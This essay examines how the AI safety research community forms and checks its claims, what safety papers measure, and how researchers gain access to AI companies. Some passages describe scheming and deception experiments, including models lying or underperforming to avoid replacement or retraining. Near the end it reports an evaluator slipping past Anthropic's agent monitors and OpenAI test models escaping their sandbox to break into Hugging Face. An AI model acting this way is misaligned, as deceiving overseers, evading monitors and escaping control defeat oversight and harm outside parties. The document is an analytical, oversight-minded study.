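The journalist Celia Ford reports in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers post findings on LessWrong, where they get quick and detailed replies. The more selective AI Alignment Forum admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Ford also cites a 2023 post by David Krueger, an AI professor, on why researchers outside universities didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A claim can therefore become widely accepted before anyone who doubts its premises has read it.

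Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check, so listeners may judge them by how many thoughtful people agree. Members do try to discourage deference. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked researchers to answer from their own "inside view" of the world and not from other people's opinions. But people who have read the same essays may make the same mistakes. If 20 equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates is only as useful as averaging about two independent ones:

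20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

The community also funds some academic research. Ahmed told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors thought of it as an ordinary grant. Ahmed had also seen forum members suggest not mentioning that a project was related to effective altruism. Readers can't take such a connection into account if they don't know about it, though a grant doesn't make a finding wrong.

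Prize competitions can reward agreement, but at least one invited disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries and first prizes of $50,000 (Schukraft 2023). When a reader asked what effect the essays had, the organiser replied that he wouldn't interpret them as "moving our views a ton", even among the judges. Perhaps the judges already knew the arguments or were hard to persuade. It would have helped if they had written down beforehand what would change their minds.

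Ahmed and colleagues conclude that this culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. They expect it to stay influential because its members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. They make a good case that the community has its own ways of training people and rewarding ideas, but a weaker one that these lead its members to wrong conclusions. They chose not to study other communities, so they can't show which of these habits are unusual. A researcher could test the habits' effect by giving people inside and outside the community the same experimental results and comparing their conclusions.

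### How members reply

Ford made a similar criticism, arguing that the community had escaped slow peer review but lost some of the scrutiny that comes with it. Members of the community responded in the comments on Transformer. One reader called most of this "a few years out of date" because training programmes now recruit well beyond the old circles, and doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. Another pointed out that most participants in MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a main conference. A third thought that any fast-moving field has to be insular. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that the community spends too little time checking its assumptions.

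A handful of comments can't show what most members think. The point about conferences is the easiest to check, but acceptance means only that reviewers approved of a paper, not that anyone repeated the experiment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited work by outsiders repeating the experiments, auditing them or red-teaming the main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such work could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, because a replication usually comes after the paper it tests. Authors could still arrange an outside test before publication, and Navaie proposes at least one hostile replication for every major safety claim.

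Nine of the ten papers had a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risk. In this small sample, researchers usually supplied qualifiers, so any missing from a headline may have been dropped later.

### Experiments that make a feared risk visible

Some of the events the community worries about, such as a model escaping human control, have not happened. Researchers therefore have to build situations in which something like the feared behaviour could appear. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper by Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, identifies four ways experimenters make these speculative risks tangible. The table below gives an invented example of each.

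| Form | Invented example | What it supports | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A model lies to its operator once in 1,000 trials | The model can lie in this situation | The model often lies |
| Stress test | Testers tell a model that they will replace it, and leave it only harmful ways to prevent this | The model's behaviour under extreme pressure | It would do the same in ordinary use |
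| Microcosm | A model runs the email of a simulated company | Its behaviour in a small imitation of a workplace | A real company would see the same |
| Behavioural signature | A model scores worse after reading that high scores lead to retraining | Its answers depend on that information | It is plotting to avoid retraining |

An existence proof, like a red team's single harmful answer, shows that something can happen but not how often. Rates from the other kinds of experiment need their qualifiers too. Suppose a model lies in 12 of 100 runs of the stress test. A paper might report "deceptive behaviour in 12% of runs under simulated threat of replacement", and a headline might turn this into "AI lies to save itself". The headline drops the qualifiers, as "safe against misuse" did with the 490 refusals, but this time the omission makes the model sound more dangerous.

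Eyal and Thieser also mapped collaboration networks and studied job advertisements. An earlier version of the work, announced in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), used 168 postings from the career site 80,000 Hours. Employers wanted academic rigour along with a taste for industry innovation, and independence of mind along with a talent for teamwork. Eyal and Thieser consider such contradictions productive, rather than signs of immaturity or deception, because they make AI safety a "trading zone", where groups with different aims can exchange people, money and results without agreeing on everything. A company, a university and a government can all support "AI safety" while meaning different things by it.

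Some people in the field are less content with this. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* also uses the idea of trading zones, but it compares judging the safety of AI today to estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without understanding nuclear physics. These views are compatible, since vague terms may help people start working together but cause trouble when somebody has to rely on a result. If a tester reports "no scheming" and means that scores didn't fall in one experiment, an official may think the tester has ruled out hidden plans.

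Long observation could show how researchers settle on such interpretations. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale University, has done fieldwork among machine-learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to a profile by NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, his dissertation explores why people who build highly capable systems often describe them as beyond comprehension and control, and how they use techniques from the human sciences and worker management to study and deploy models. The publications in the profile are about blockchain, finance and similar subjects, and he does not seem to have published an article from the Bay Area fieldwork yet.

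### What published papers measure

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, in order to count the evidence that researchers use. This yielded 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A paper could use several kinds of method or evidence.

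| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inner workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers studied people. Part of this gap comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety research. They counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, because leading developers use a similar definition in their risk policies. Research on discrimination or privacy mostly went into the ethics group. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simpler definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research, but argue that it conflicts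 with how the field's researchers and organisations talk. Under that definition, the two groups would merge, and about 7% of the combined papers would study people.

The 1.1% figure counts only papers whose abstracts mention such work, and a team that asked 20 people to check some answers might leave that out of its abstract. The agreement checks in the paper's main text cover other labels, such as whether an abstract mentions social harm, but not the labels for kinds of evidence. Still, there would have to be a great many errors for such work to be common.

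The counts are a poor guide to the experiments that Eyal and Thieser describe, because only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods of controlling an untrustworthy model. Much of the work on these topics appears on forums and company websites instead. A broader survey, described in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, likewise found that very few safety papers dealt explicitly with human extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk.

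Automated metrics are the right evidence for some questions, such as whether a model can write working malicious code, but they may mislead on questions about how people respond to a model. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) gives the example of tools that explain a model's decisions. The tools' designers assumed that explanations would help people work with AI, but later experiments showed that explanations can make people rely on it too much.

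Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why so few study people. Respondents across disciplines agreed that such research was valuable, although those with a technical background tended to value it less. Their biggest barriers were practical, chiefly time, money and access to participants. One interviewee complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric" and called a score from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested than most researchers in studying people. Even so, the findings suggest that the 1% reflects practical barriers to such research as well as beliefs about its value, and that some researchers use measures they don't fully trust.

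### Two groups that seldom write together

Researchers might correct one another's habits if they worked together more. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) analysed co-authorship in AI safety and ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, and limited the author network to the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them.

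In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The share was lower for each camp separately, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the overall total but also counts in each camp's total. These percentages imply that of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If people had chosen partners regardless of camp, about half of the collaborations would have been within one camp.

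The links between the camps are also concentrated, with 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of them. If a few authors changed subject, many of these links would disappear.

However, 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, so the two groups may share more subjects than co-authors. People can also read and accept each other's evidence without writing a paper together, and this method can't detect that. The study shows that the groups are socially separate, but not how differently they would judge the same result.

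### How a shared outlook strengthens claims of danger

Someone who expects models to deceive people will reach a stronger conclusion from an ambiguous result than someone who doesn't. Suppose a model's odd answer is three times as likely if the model is scheming as if it is confused. A researcher who thought scheming was 50% likely should now put it at 75%, while one who started at 5% should move only to about 14%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same answer. If everyone who reviews a paper started at 50%, the conclusion that the model is "probably scheming" may seem to come from the experiment when much of it came from what the reviewers already believed.

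Ford quotes researchers who warn that concern about AI may lead people to over-interpret results "in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". These researchers compare research on scheming with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. They point out that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

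The outlook also affects how people read a passed test. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who passed drug tests while doping, to show how hard it is to tell good behaviour from the appearance of it. Navaie goes further and writes that a pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

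The first point is sound, but the second holds only in special cases. Suppose that 20% of models are deceptive, and that deceptive models fail a certain test 10% of the time and honest ones 1% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 20% to about 71%, while a pass lowers it only slightly, to 18.5%. A pass could raise the probability only if deceptive models passed more often than honest ones, and in that case a failure would lower it. Researchers who treat both results as signs of danger can't learn anything from the test.

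Inside companies, there can also be pressure against claims of danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. This is one person's account, but if it is right, a safety researcher at such a company could face colleagues who accept signs of danger too easily and managers who are reluctant to publish them. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different results.

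### What the critics have in common

People who criticise the safety community have shared commitments too. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. One of the issue's editors, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had designed a "supportive peer review", and the other, Jenna Burrell, said that contributors had reviewed each other's work. Earlier reviewers elsewhere had called some of the papers too negative about the community or too quick to generalise, which the editors saw as pressure not to discuss power. They may have been right, but criticism of a paper for generalising too much is sometimes valid.

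*Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how critics can find a community of their own. Its authors felt alienated among computational researchers and looked for other places to discuss their concerns. They held a reading group on a paper that traces modern AI to eugenic ideas, and found it a welcome change. *Abstracted Away* grew out of a later conversation in which three of them affirmed one another's goals. Similarly, Ahmed has heard people say that they don't agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but like the community.

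Ford's criticism of the field appeared in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports the field. Ford disclosed this in the article.

None of these ties shows that a criticism is wrong. Silva and Oduro are strongly committed to the view that nobody can achieve safety while leaving racism against Black people unaddressed, but they also set out three expectations and named the results that would contradict each one. For example, they expected safety research to rely on evidence measured on models, and said this expectation would be wrong if safety papers used evidence from people, audits and deployed systems nearly as often as ethics papers did. Researchers who expect models to scheme and colleagues who doubt it could do the same by agreeing before an experiment which results would count against each side.

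## Who gets access, who talks and what insiders leave out

Most evidence about how safety claims are made comes from people who agreed to talk or companies that let researchers in. Participants may hold things back, and those who refuse may work differently. Researchers usually report how many people they interviewed but say little about who turned them down or what a company stopped them from doing. Scheuerman's *In the Walled Garden* (2024) gives an unusually full account of both.

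### Four obstacles in five years

Scheuerman spent five years doing research on and inside technology companies. Scheuerman did three of the studies as an independent outsider, with 86 participants and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation. The participants included engineers, product managers, and contract workers who label data or moderate content. Scheuerman also worked inside companies as a collaborator or on temporary contracts. Much of this research concerned computer vision (software that interprets images), and none focused on the safety teams of frontier laboratories.

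Finding participants was the first difficulty. Industry colleagues posted a call for volunteers on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology employees, but it mostly drew criticism and suspicion. Introductions from insiders and direct messages worked better, and having a company email address during one project helped Scheuerman win people's trust. Even so, recruiting for a single study took about a year. Research scientists were easier to find online than software engineers and data scientists. This could skew a study of safety claims, because the scientist who published a testing method may not have run the tests before a release.

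Confidentiality agreements frightened many of the people Scheuerman did find. One woman had left her company over ethical concerns and had never spoken about her time there. "The NDA is really the fear," she said, referring to her non-disclosure agreement. Some people agreed to an interview and then withdrew because of a new controversy at their company, so researchers may lose informants just when the public most wants to hear from them. At one company, staff privately discussed whether Scheuerman should have to sign an agreement too. One employee's rule of thumb was that, without a signature, staff could discuss anything the company had published but should keep everything else "abstract or high-level." An interview that follows this rule will add little to the company's own account.

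Signing an agreement with a company gives a researcher more access but less control. Scheuerman did one project under such an agreement and published the work with the team's permission and guidance, but the company eventually took back the data. After that, Scheuerman could not have returned to the original material if another researcher had questioned the findings. Scheuerman advises others in this position to write up their results quickly or, if they can't copy the data, to keep anonymised notes.

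Employees also have little to gain from taking part. "The incentive structure is just to create products and ship it," a user experience researcher at a large company said. Managers rarely count an interview with an academic as an achievement, and some companies forbid staff to accept payment for one. An executive at a small company complained that academics wanted the company to change its practice to suit their research. A lack of incentives can also keep a finished study from being published. Scheuerman completed a study for a company on how important people thought identity characteristics were in computer vision, but had no permission to publish it, and colleagues there had no reason to help.

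The hardest obstacles were contracts and company review. Scheuerman and colleagues at a large technology company wanted to interview the contract workers who labelled its data. They learned from data teams and lawyers that the workers' contracts ruled out contacting them individually or collecting details such as race and gender. Scheuerman studied freelancers and the staff of a separate data company instead.

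In another project, Scheuerman and an industry team wanted to measure content moderators' physical reactions to the material they reviewed. The company due to provide the moderators refused. It feared that knowing certain things might make it legally liable, and that a leak would be especially damaging while the press was reporting on moderators' well-being. It later approved a version that used interviews, surveys and card-sorting tasks, which could show what moderators thought of the material but not how their bodies responded to it. Someone who read only the results would not know that the company had rejected a different study.

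Scheuerman doesn't say how many requests companies refused in total, so these episodes show what can happen but not how often. Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect, including their customers' identities. Scheuerman suggests that a researcher and a company agree in advance on exceptions to confidentiality, so that the researcher can still publish useful findings. Scheuerman also suggests that companies list employees who are willing to talk, but acknowledges that a company could use such a list to promote the views it likes.

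### What employees, collaborators and outsiders can publish

Researchers who see more of a company's work usually have less freedom to write about it.

| Researcher | What they can usually see | What they can usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| First-party (employee) | Daily work, internal messages, unreleased results | What the company's reviewers approve |
| Second-party (collaborator or contractor under confidentiality terms) | The teams and documents that the company opens to them | What the agreement allows, sometimes after review |
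| Third-party (independent outsider) | Public documents and what volunteers tell them | Their own conclusions, within their promises to participants |

Company reviewers may check a paper for legal violations, unethical treatment of participants, trade secrets and anything that makes the company look bad. Scheuerman notes that these reviews overlap, so what a company calls an ethics review may also protect its image. A university ethics board can also reject a study, but it has less reason to worry about a company's reputation.

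Employees don't see everything either. Some companies in Scheuerman's research did not track how customers used their services, because of privacy concerns, and staff often did not know what their models were used for. An employee could therefore know exactly how colleagues had tested a model without knowing whether the tests resembled how customers used it.

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) is a rare first-party account, a study of a public-sector machine-learning project from January 2025 to March 2026. Its first author was an engineer on the team and had access to all the project's documents and to people on both the development and government sides. But this role also meant interviewing colleagues and analysing decisions the author had helped make. An outsider could more easily have asked whether those decisions were mistakes, but might never have learned about some of them.

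### Who accepted an invitation

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who studied red-teaming datasets, reported how many people they invited as well as how many accepted.

| Group | Invited | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Everyone else | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| Total | 76 | 22 | 29% |

The lower rate for industry fits Scheuerman's experience, but the numbers are too small to establish a difference. If people in industry had been as willing as everyone else, there would still have been about a 25% chance that three or fewer of the 16 accepted.

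Refusals also explain only part of the shortage of industry participants. If the 16 had accepted at the same rate as the others, the study would have had about five industry participants instead of three. How the study found candidates probably mattered more. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public sites for datasets and papers, and only 19 of the 107 people they identified came solely from industry. The search could not find company red-teamers who never publish their prompts.

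Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming as a search for prompts that work, but another 54 people were invited and either declined or did not reply. The share of all invitees who hold this view could be anywhere from 26%, if none of those 54 share it, to 97%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range.

Scheuerman suspects that employees who take part despite the risks tend to believe in sharing knowledge. They might also test models more carefully than their colleagues, which would make a company look better than it is, or be more critical of their employer, which would make it look worse. Researchers could learn something about this by asking those who decline to take part one or two short questions, such as whether they had ever seen a test result delay a release.

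### Reasons to hold back or misremember

Interviewees may want to make a good impression, a tendency that researchers call social desirability bias. Li and colleagues warn that the five benchmark developers they interviewed may have wanted to appear competent. That makes the developers' admissions more believable than their boasts. Most of them, for example, admitted that they had not updated their benchmarks. But what makes a good impression depends on the listener. One developer called safety benchmarks "quite lacking" and worried that they gave companies "a false sense" of safety. She may well have been right, but such remarks are also likely to impress researchers who study the weaknesses of benchmarks.

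People also remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out. A manager could sincerely recall a model's testing as thorough if nothing went wrong after release, or recall having had doubts all along if the model caused a scandal. Asking about published datasets, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did, helps establish what people did, but not what they had expected to find, unless somebody wrote that down at the time.

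Insiders can also be sincerely loyal to their colleagues. The head of data science at a small company that made AI for job interviews told Scheuerman that academics imagined people in business as greedy and "soulless", which was "definitely not true". People who like and respect their colleagues tend to explain any shortcuts those colleagues took by the pressures they faced. Those explanations may be correct, but a researcher who hears only from loyal staff may not hear about shortcuts that had no good reason.

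Former employees can often speak more freely, but some left because they were unhappy. In an invented example, 20 of a laboratory's 100 safety staff think it rushed its final tests. Ten people leave, including eight who hold this view. A researcher who interviews everyone who left will find that 80% think the tests were rushed, while one who interviews everyone who stayed will get about 13%. Neither figure matches the 20% in the original team, even if everybody answers honestly.

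An insider with a grievance can still give a true account. Yann LeCun was leaving Meta when he criticised its Llama 4 results, but he said exactly what the team had done with the benchmarks, which others could check. A former employee who says only that a company "doesn't care about safety" gives a researcher much less to check.

Researchers usually protect informants by keeping them anonymous, which is difficult in such a small field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Suppose that 300 people are spread evenly over three companies, with four specialisms in each. That leaves 25 people per specialism. If a fifth of them are senior and two-fifths of the senior staff are women, the description "a senior woman who tested for cyber risks at company A" fits two people. To protect her,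 a researcher would have to leave out the company or the specialism, so readers could no longer connect her account to a particular model. Staff may have become more cautious since October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a disputed case about their handling of sensitive information.

### The researcher's sympathies

Researchers bring their own loyalties and dislikes. To gain participants' trust, Scheuerman told them that the aim was to understand their work, not to unearth scandals or publish anything to harm them or their companies. This worked, and some participants then felt free to complain about academics. But a researcher who has given such an assurance may find it awkward to publish a damaging discovery. Scheuerman was also preparing training for the data company that had provided access, which could be a fair return for its help but is also a reason to stay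 on good terms.

Other researchers start out critical. In *Encoding the Future*, the grant summary for his Bay Area fieldwork, Kaplan (2024) describes generative AI as "already impactful—and harmful" before he has results. He might still report fairly on people who disagree, and a sceptic may ask questions that an admirer would not think of. Readers can check whether the finished work justifies that description or assumes it.

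Researchers' sympathy for a method can also affect what respondents tell them. Bo and colleagues found that safety and ethics researchers valued studies of people, and they state that every member of their own team had conducted such studies. Respondents who thought this kind of research was a waste of time might have been reluctant to tell them so. The disclosure doesn't correct for this, but it lets readers see which way the answers might lean.

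### Whether closeness brings doubt

Researchers who want to know how good a test is need to consider whom to ask, because the people who ran it may be more doubtful than their colleagues. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie proposed that certainty about a technology depends on a person's distance from the work. In his account, the people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain because they have seen the difficulties. Committed users, who rely on the results without producing them, are the most certain. People who are hostile to the technology, or committed to a rival one, are the most uncertain. He called the users' low point on a graph of uncertainty against distance the "certainty trough". *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents the pattern as a correction to the idea that people simply become more confident the closer they are to a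 technology.

Climate science shows that people close to the work can have doubts about it. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on the models. Her doubts are about particular weaknesses that she tests for, unlike those of someone who rejects climate science altogether.

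The evidence from AI fits the pattern only partly. The benchmark developers' low opinion of safety benchmarks matches what MacKenzie would expect of people close to the work. He would also expect benchmark users to be more confident, but few of the 19 whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed treated a score as proof that a model was good enough. Perhaps they knew too much about benchmarks to count as typical users. Executives, salespeople or customers who see only the summary of a system card might fit the trough better, but neither study compared such people with the testers.

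The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen examined the trough by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it difficult to separate producers from users, partly because people in several places contributed to the same model. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. This suggests that the people who build something aren't always the best judges of its accuracy. Similarly, a nurse who used a chatbot every day could notice a dangerous recurring error that its testers hadn't thought to look for.

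MacKenzie's pattern describes how sure people are, not whether they are right. To find out both, a researcher could ask testers, salespeople and critics how likely each of ten safety claims is to turn out false. If three turned out false, a tester who had said 30% every time would have judged the overall risk well. A salesperson who had said 5% would have been too confident, and a critic who had said 80% too doubtful. Until someone does this, a study that interviews only testers may make a company seem more doubtful about a claim than the executives who approved it were.

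### Records opened by an official inquiry

Researchers can sometimes study a decision without the organisation's permission. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against launching in such cold, but the company's managers overruled them and recommended the launch.

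The sociologist Diane Vaughan did not witness the events she analyzed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She relied largely on records that official investigations had made public, including transcripts of interviews by government investigators and more than 100,000 pages of NASA and contractor documents. She also did her own interviews.

Vaughan found from the records that NASA's rules allowed it to waive certain launch restrictions. She had begun by suspecting, much as many people believed, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, and at first she took the waivers for violations. Over several years, engineers had found damage to the seals after flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the next damaged seal easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

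A similar history of an AI company might follow one kind of harmful answer through several releases. Staff could call it a serious problem in one model, a known limitation in the next and expected behaviour in the third, without anyone breaking a rule. An interviewer who arrived only then might never hear that staff had once been alarmed.

Papers written before an accident are free of hindsight about it, which is their great advantage over later interviews. The shuttle records also covered earlier flights that had returned safely, so Vaughan could see how people had reasoned when nothing went wrong. But documents leave out much of what people say to each other, and witnesses who talk to official investigators may worry about blame. Researchers also depend on an authority that can force an organisation to hand over its papers, which usually happens only after a disaster. A lawsuit or a legislative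 inquiry could force AI companies to do the same, though lawyers would choose which papers to demand to suit their own purposes.

### What exists on frontier laboratories

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an ethnography of a frontier laboratory's safety team, though several works come close in different ways.

Kaplan's project is the most promising. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which supports anthropological research, approved its grant in April 2024. Kaplan planned to combine observation, interviews and media analysis at "official industry sites" and in places where AI researchers spend time outside work. The project follows two visions of the future, one in which AI makes humanity flourish and one in which it destroys civilisation. Kaplan worked at an AI start-up and a management consultancy before starting the doctorate, according to NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge.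 Neither the grant summary nor the institute's profile names the companies or mentions access to a safety team.

Other academics have studied the wider AI safety community. Navaie calls the study by Ahmed and colleagues an ethnography, but it covered the community's forums, papers and competitions rather than a company. An undated notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy announced a talk on two projects then in progress. One was on the epistemic culture of AI safety, which is also the subject of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, and the other was on the work practices of people in AI alignment. The second project does not seem to have led to a published study.

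In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers inside AI laboratories for what she calls "AI ethnographies". When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea, many because they expected few jobs to be left. These conversations are interviews, though Sun also goes to the industry's parties and conferences, which is closer to observation. The interviews suggest that researchers can be gloomier about jobs in private than their companies are in public. They don't show how anyone at a laboratory tests a model or words a result, and nobody else can check what the researchers said because they are anonymous.

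Books and articles by outsiders add some history. *What just happened?*, a critical essay about how alignment researchers helped to advance AI capabilities, names the writers Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby as outsiders who also noticed this. Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 for an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In three days, a reporter can notice tension between a company's public image and its working habits, but can't follow a test from design to publication.

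First-hand accounts also cover smaller safety organisations. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit to a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of alignment. Its author was an invited guest, curious about the research. The center does not release models to the public, so the visit could not show how a team decides that a product is safe enough to sell.

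Independent evaluators have recently had access to some laboratories similar to an employee's, but their task was to assess risks, not to study how colleagues reach agreement. Without an ethnography, claims about what happens inside a frontier safety team, such as how often its criteria drift, remain inferences from other workplaces or from what a few insiders have said. An observer might find that these teams keep better records and argue more carefully than outsiders suppose.

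### Getting more from limited access

A researcher can gain trust by doing the job. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students joined a security operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. They trained as junior analysts, worked regular shifts and handled the same alerts as everyone else, until their colleagues regarded them as part of the team. They noted delays, moments of uncertainty and casual remarks that people might not have thought worth mentioning in an interview. A doctoral student could join an AI laboratory's red team in the same way for the length of one release, but would see only one site and might come to share the team's assumptions.

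Even limited observation can change a researcher's question. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as a project with a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI. After observing about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions, the researchers concluded that practitioners' resistance to using such tools at all was the more pressing problem. Interviews about how to improve a checklist could easily have missed this. However, the researchers were not allowed to record, and they did not observe everyday development work or private conversations, where people may have talked about responsible AI differently.

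Employees may be more willing to take part if someone other than management has reviewed the study. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) recruited participants at a semiconductor company after its workers' council, which represents employees, had reviewed the full protocol, including the privacy statement and consent form. A council has less reason than a communications department to protect the company's image. American laboratories generally have no such council, but a university's legal staff can do part of its job. At Scheuerman's university, they certify when a study poses little legal risk to participants.

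Researchers can also compare several accounts of one event with documents from the time. Many of Scheuerman's participants knew little about the history of their company's products, so talking to several people who had worked on the same product helped to fill the gaps. This method would suit Anthropic's change of a risk rating from "low" to "very low" in its June 2026 system card. A researcher could separately interview the person who assessed the risk, the one who wrote the summary and the one who approved the correction before showing them the dated drafts. If all three had agreed on an explanation beforehand, their matching accounts would be weak evidence, but the drafts might still contradict them.

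*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* used several of these safeguards. The researchers kept notes on their own reactions and let participants confirm, correct or contest the reconstruction of events. They combined the accounts using a protocol fixed in advance, and the second author reviewed all of the first author's coding. Letting participants respond catches errors, but it also gives them a chance to soften embarrassing passages. Where confidentiality allows, researchers can deal with this by publishing the original reconstruction alongside the objection.

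Finally, readers need to know the researcher's position, which includes more than academic training. In their positionality statement, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain how their expertise in data studies, language processing and online safety shaped their questions. The statement doesn't discuss the first author's job at IBM, which develops AI itself, or the IBM internship during which the other lead author did the research. The paper discloses both facts on its first page, but readers might have liked to know whether IBM had any say in the study. A fuller statement would list who paid for the research, who could block publication, which agreements the researchers signed, what they promised participants and which proposals the company refused.

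## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let independent evaluators work inside their offices to judge the risks of the companies' own use of AI.

### What an embedded assessment involves

Independent testers of frontier models have mostly worked from outside the company, sending prompts to a model the developer gave them access to. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this approach misses risks that depend on a company's internal practices. For example, developers now use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, to write code and run experiments. An outsider with access only to the model can't tell what these agents are allowed to do inside the company or whether anyone checks them. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work at the developer's offices and can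 see about as much as employees who do similar risk assessments.

Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and Charnock and colleagues borrow some of the rules that govern them. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

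Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. They also say the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request for information. Under their proposal, the developer could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions.

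They also mention a weaker option, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but if companies withdrew mainly from assessments that were going badly, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, did the first embedded assessment in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure, which supports the case for having evaluators work inside AI companies.

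METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that its researcher, acting in place of an AI model, had got past the monitors "with modest effort". It added that current models would find this very hard, because if the monitors had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught them almost immediately. Reporting only one half of this finding would give readers the opposite impression from reporting only the other.

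The second assessment followed an incident in July, when models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The material was also too extensive for a small team to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

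Being on site still helped the evaluators, who asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw gaps. But they were investigating a past event, largely from records the company supplied.

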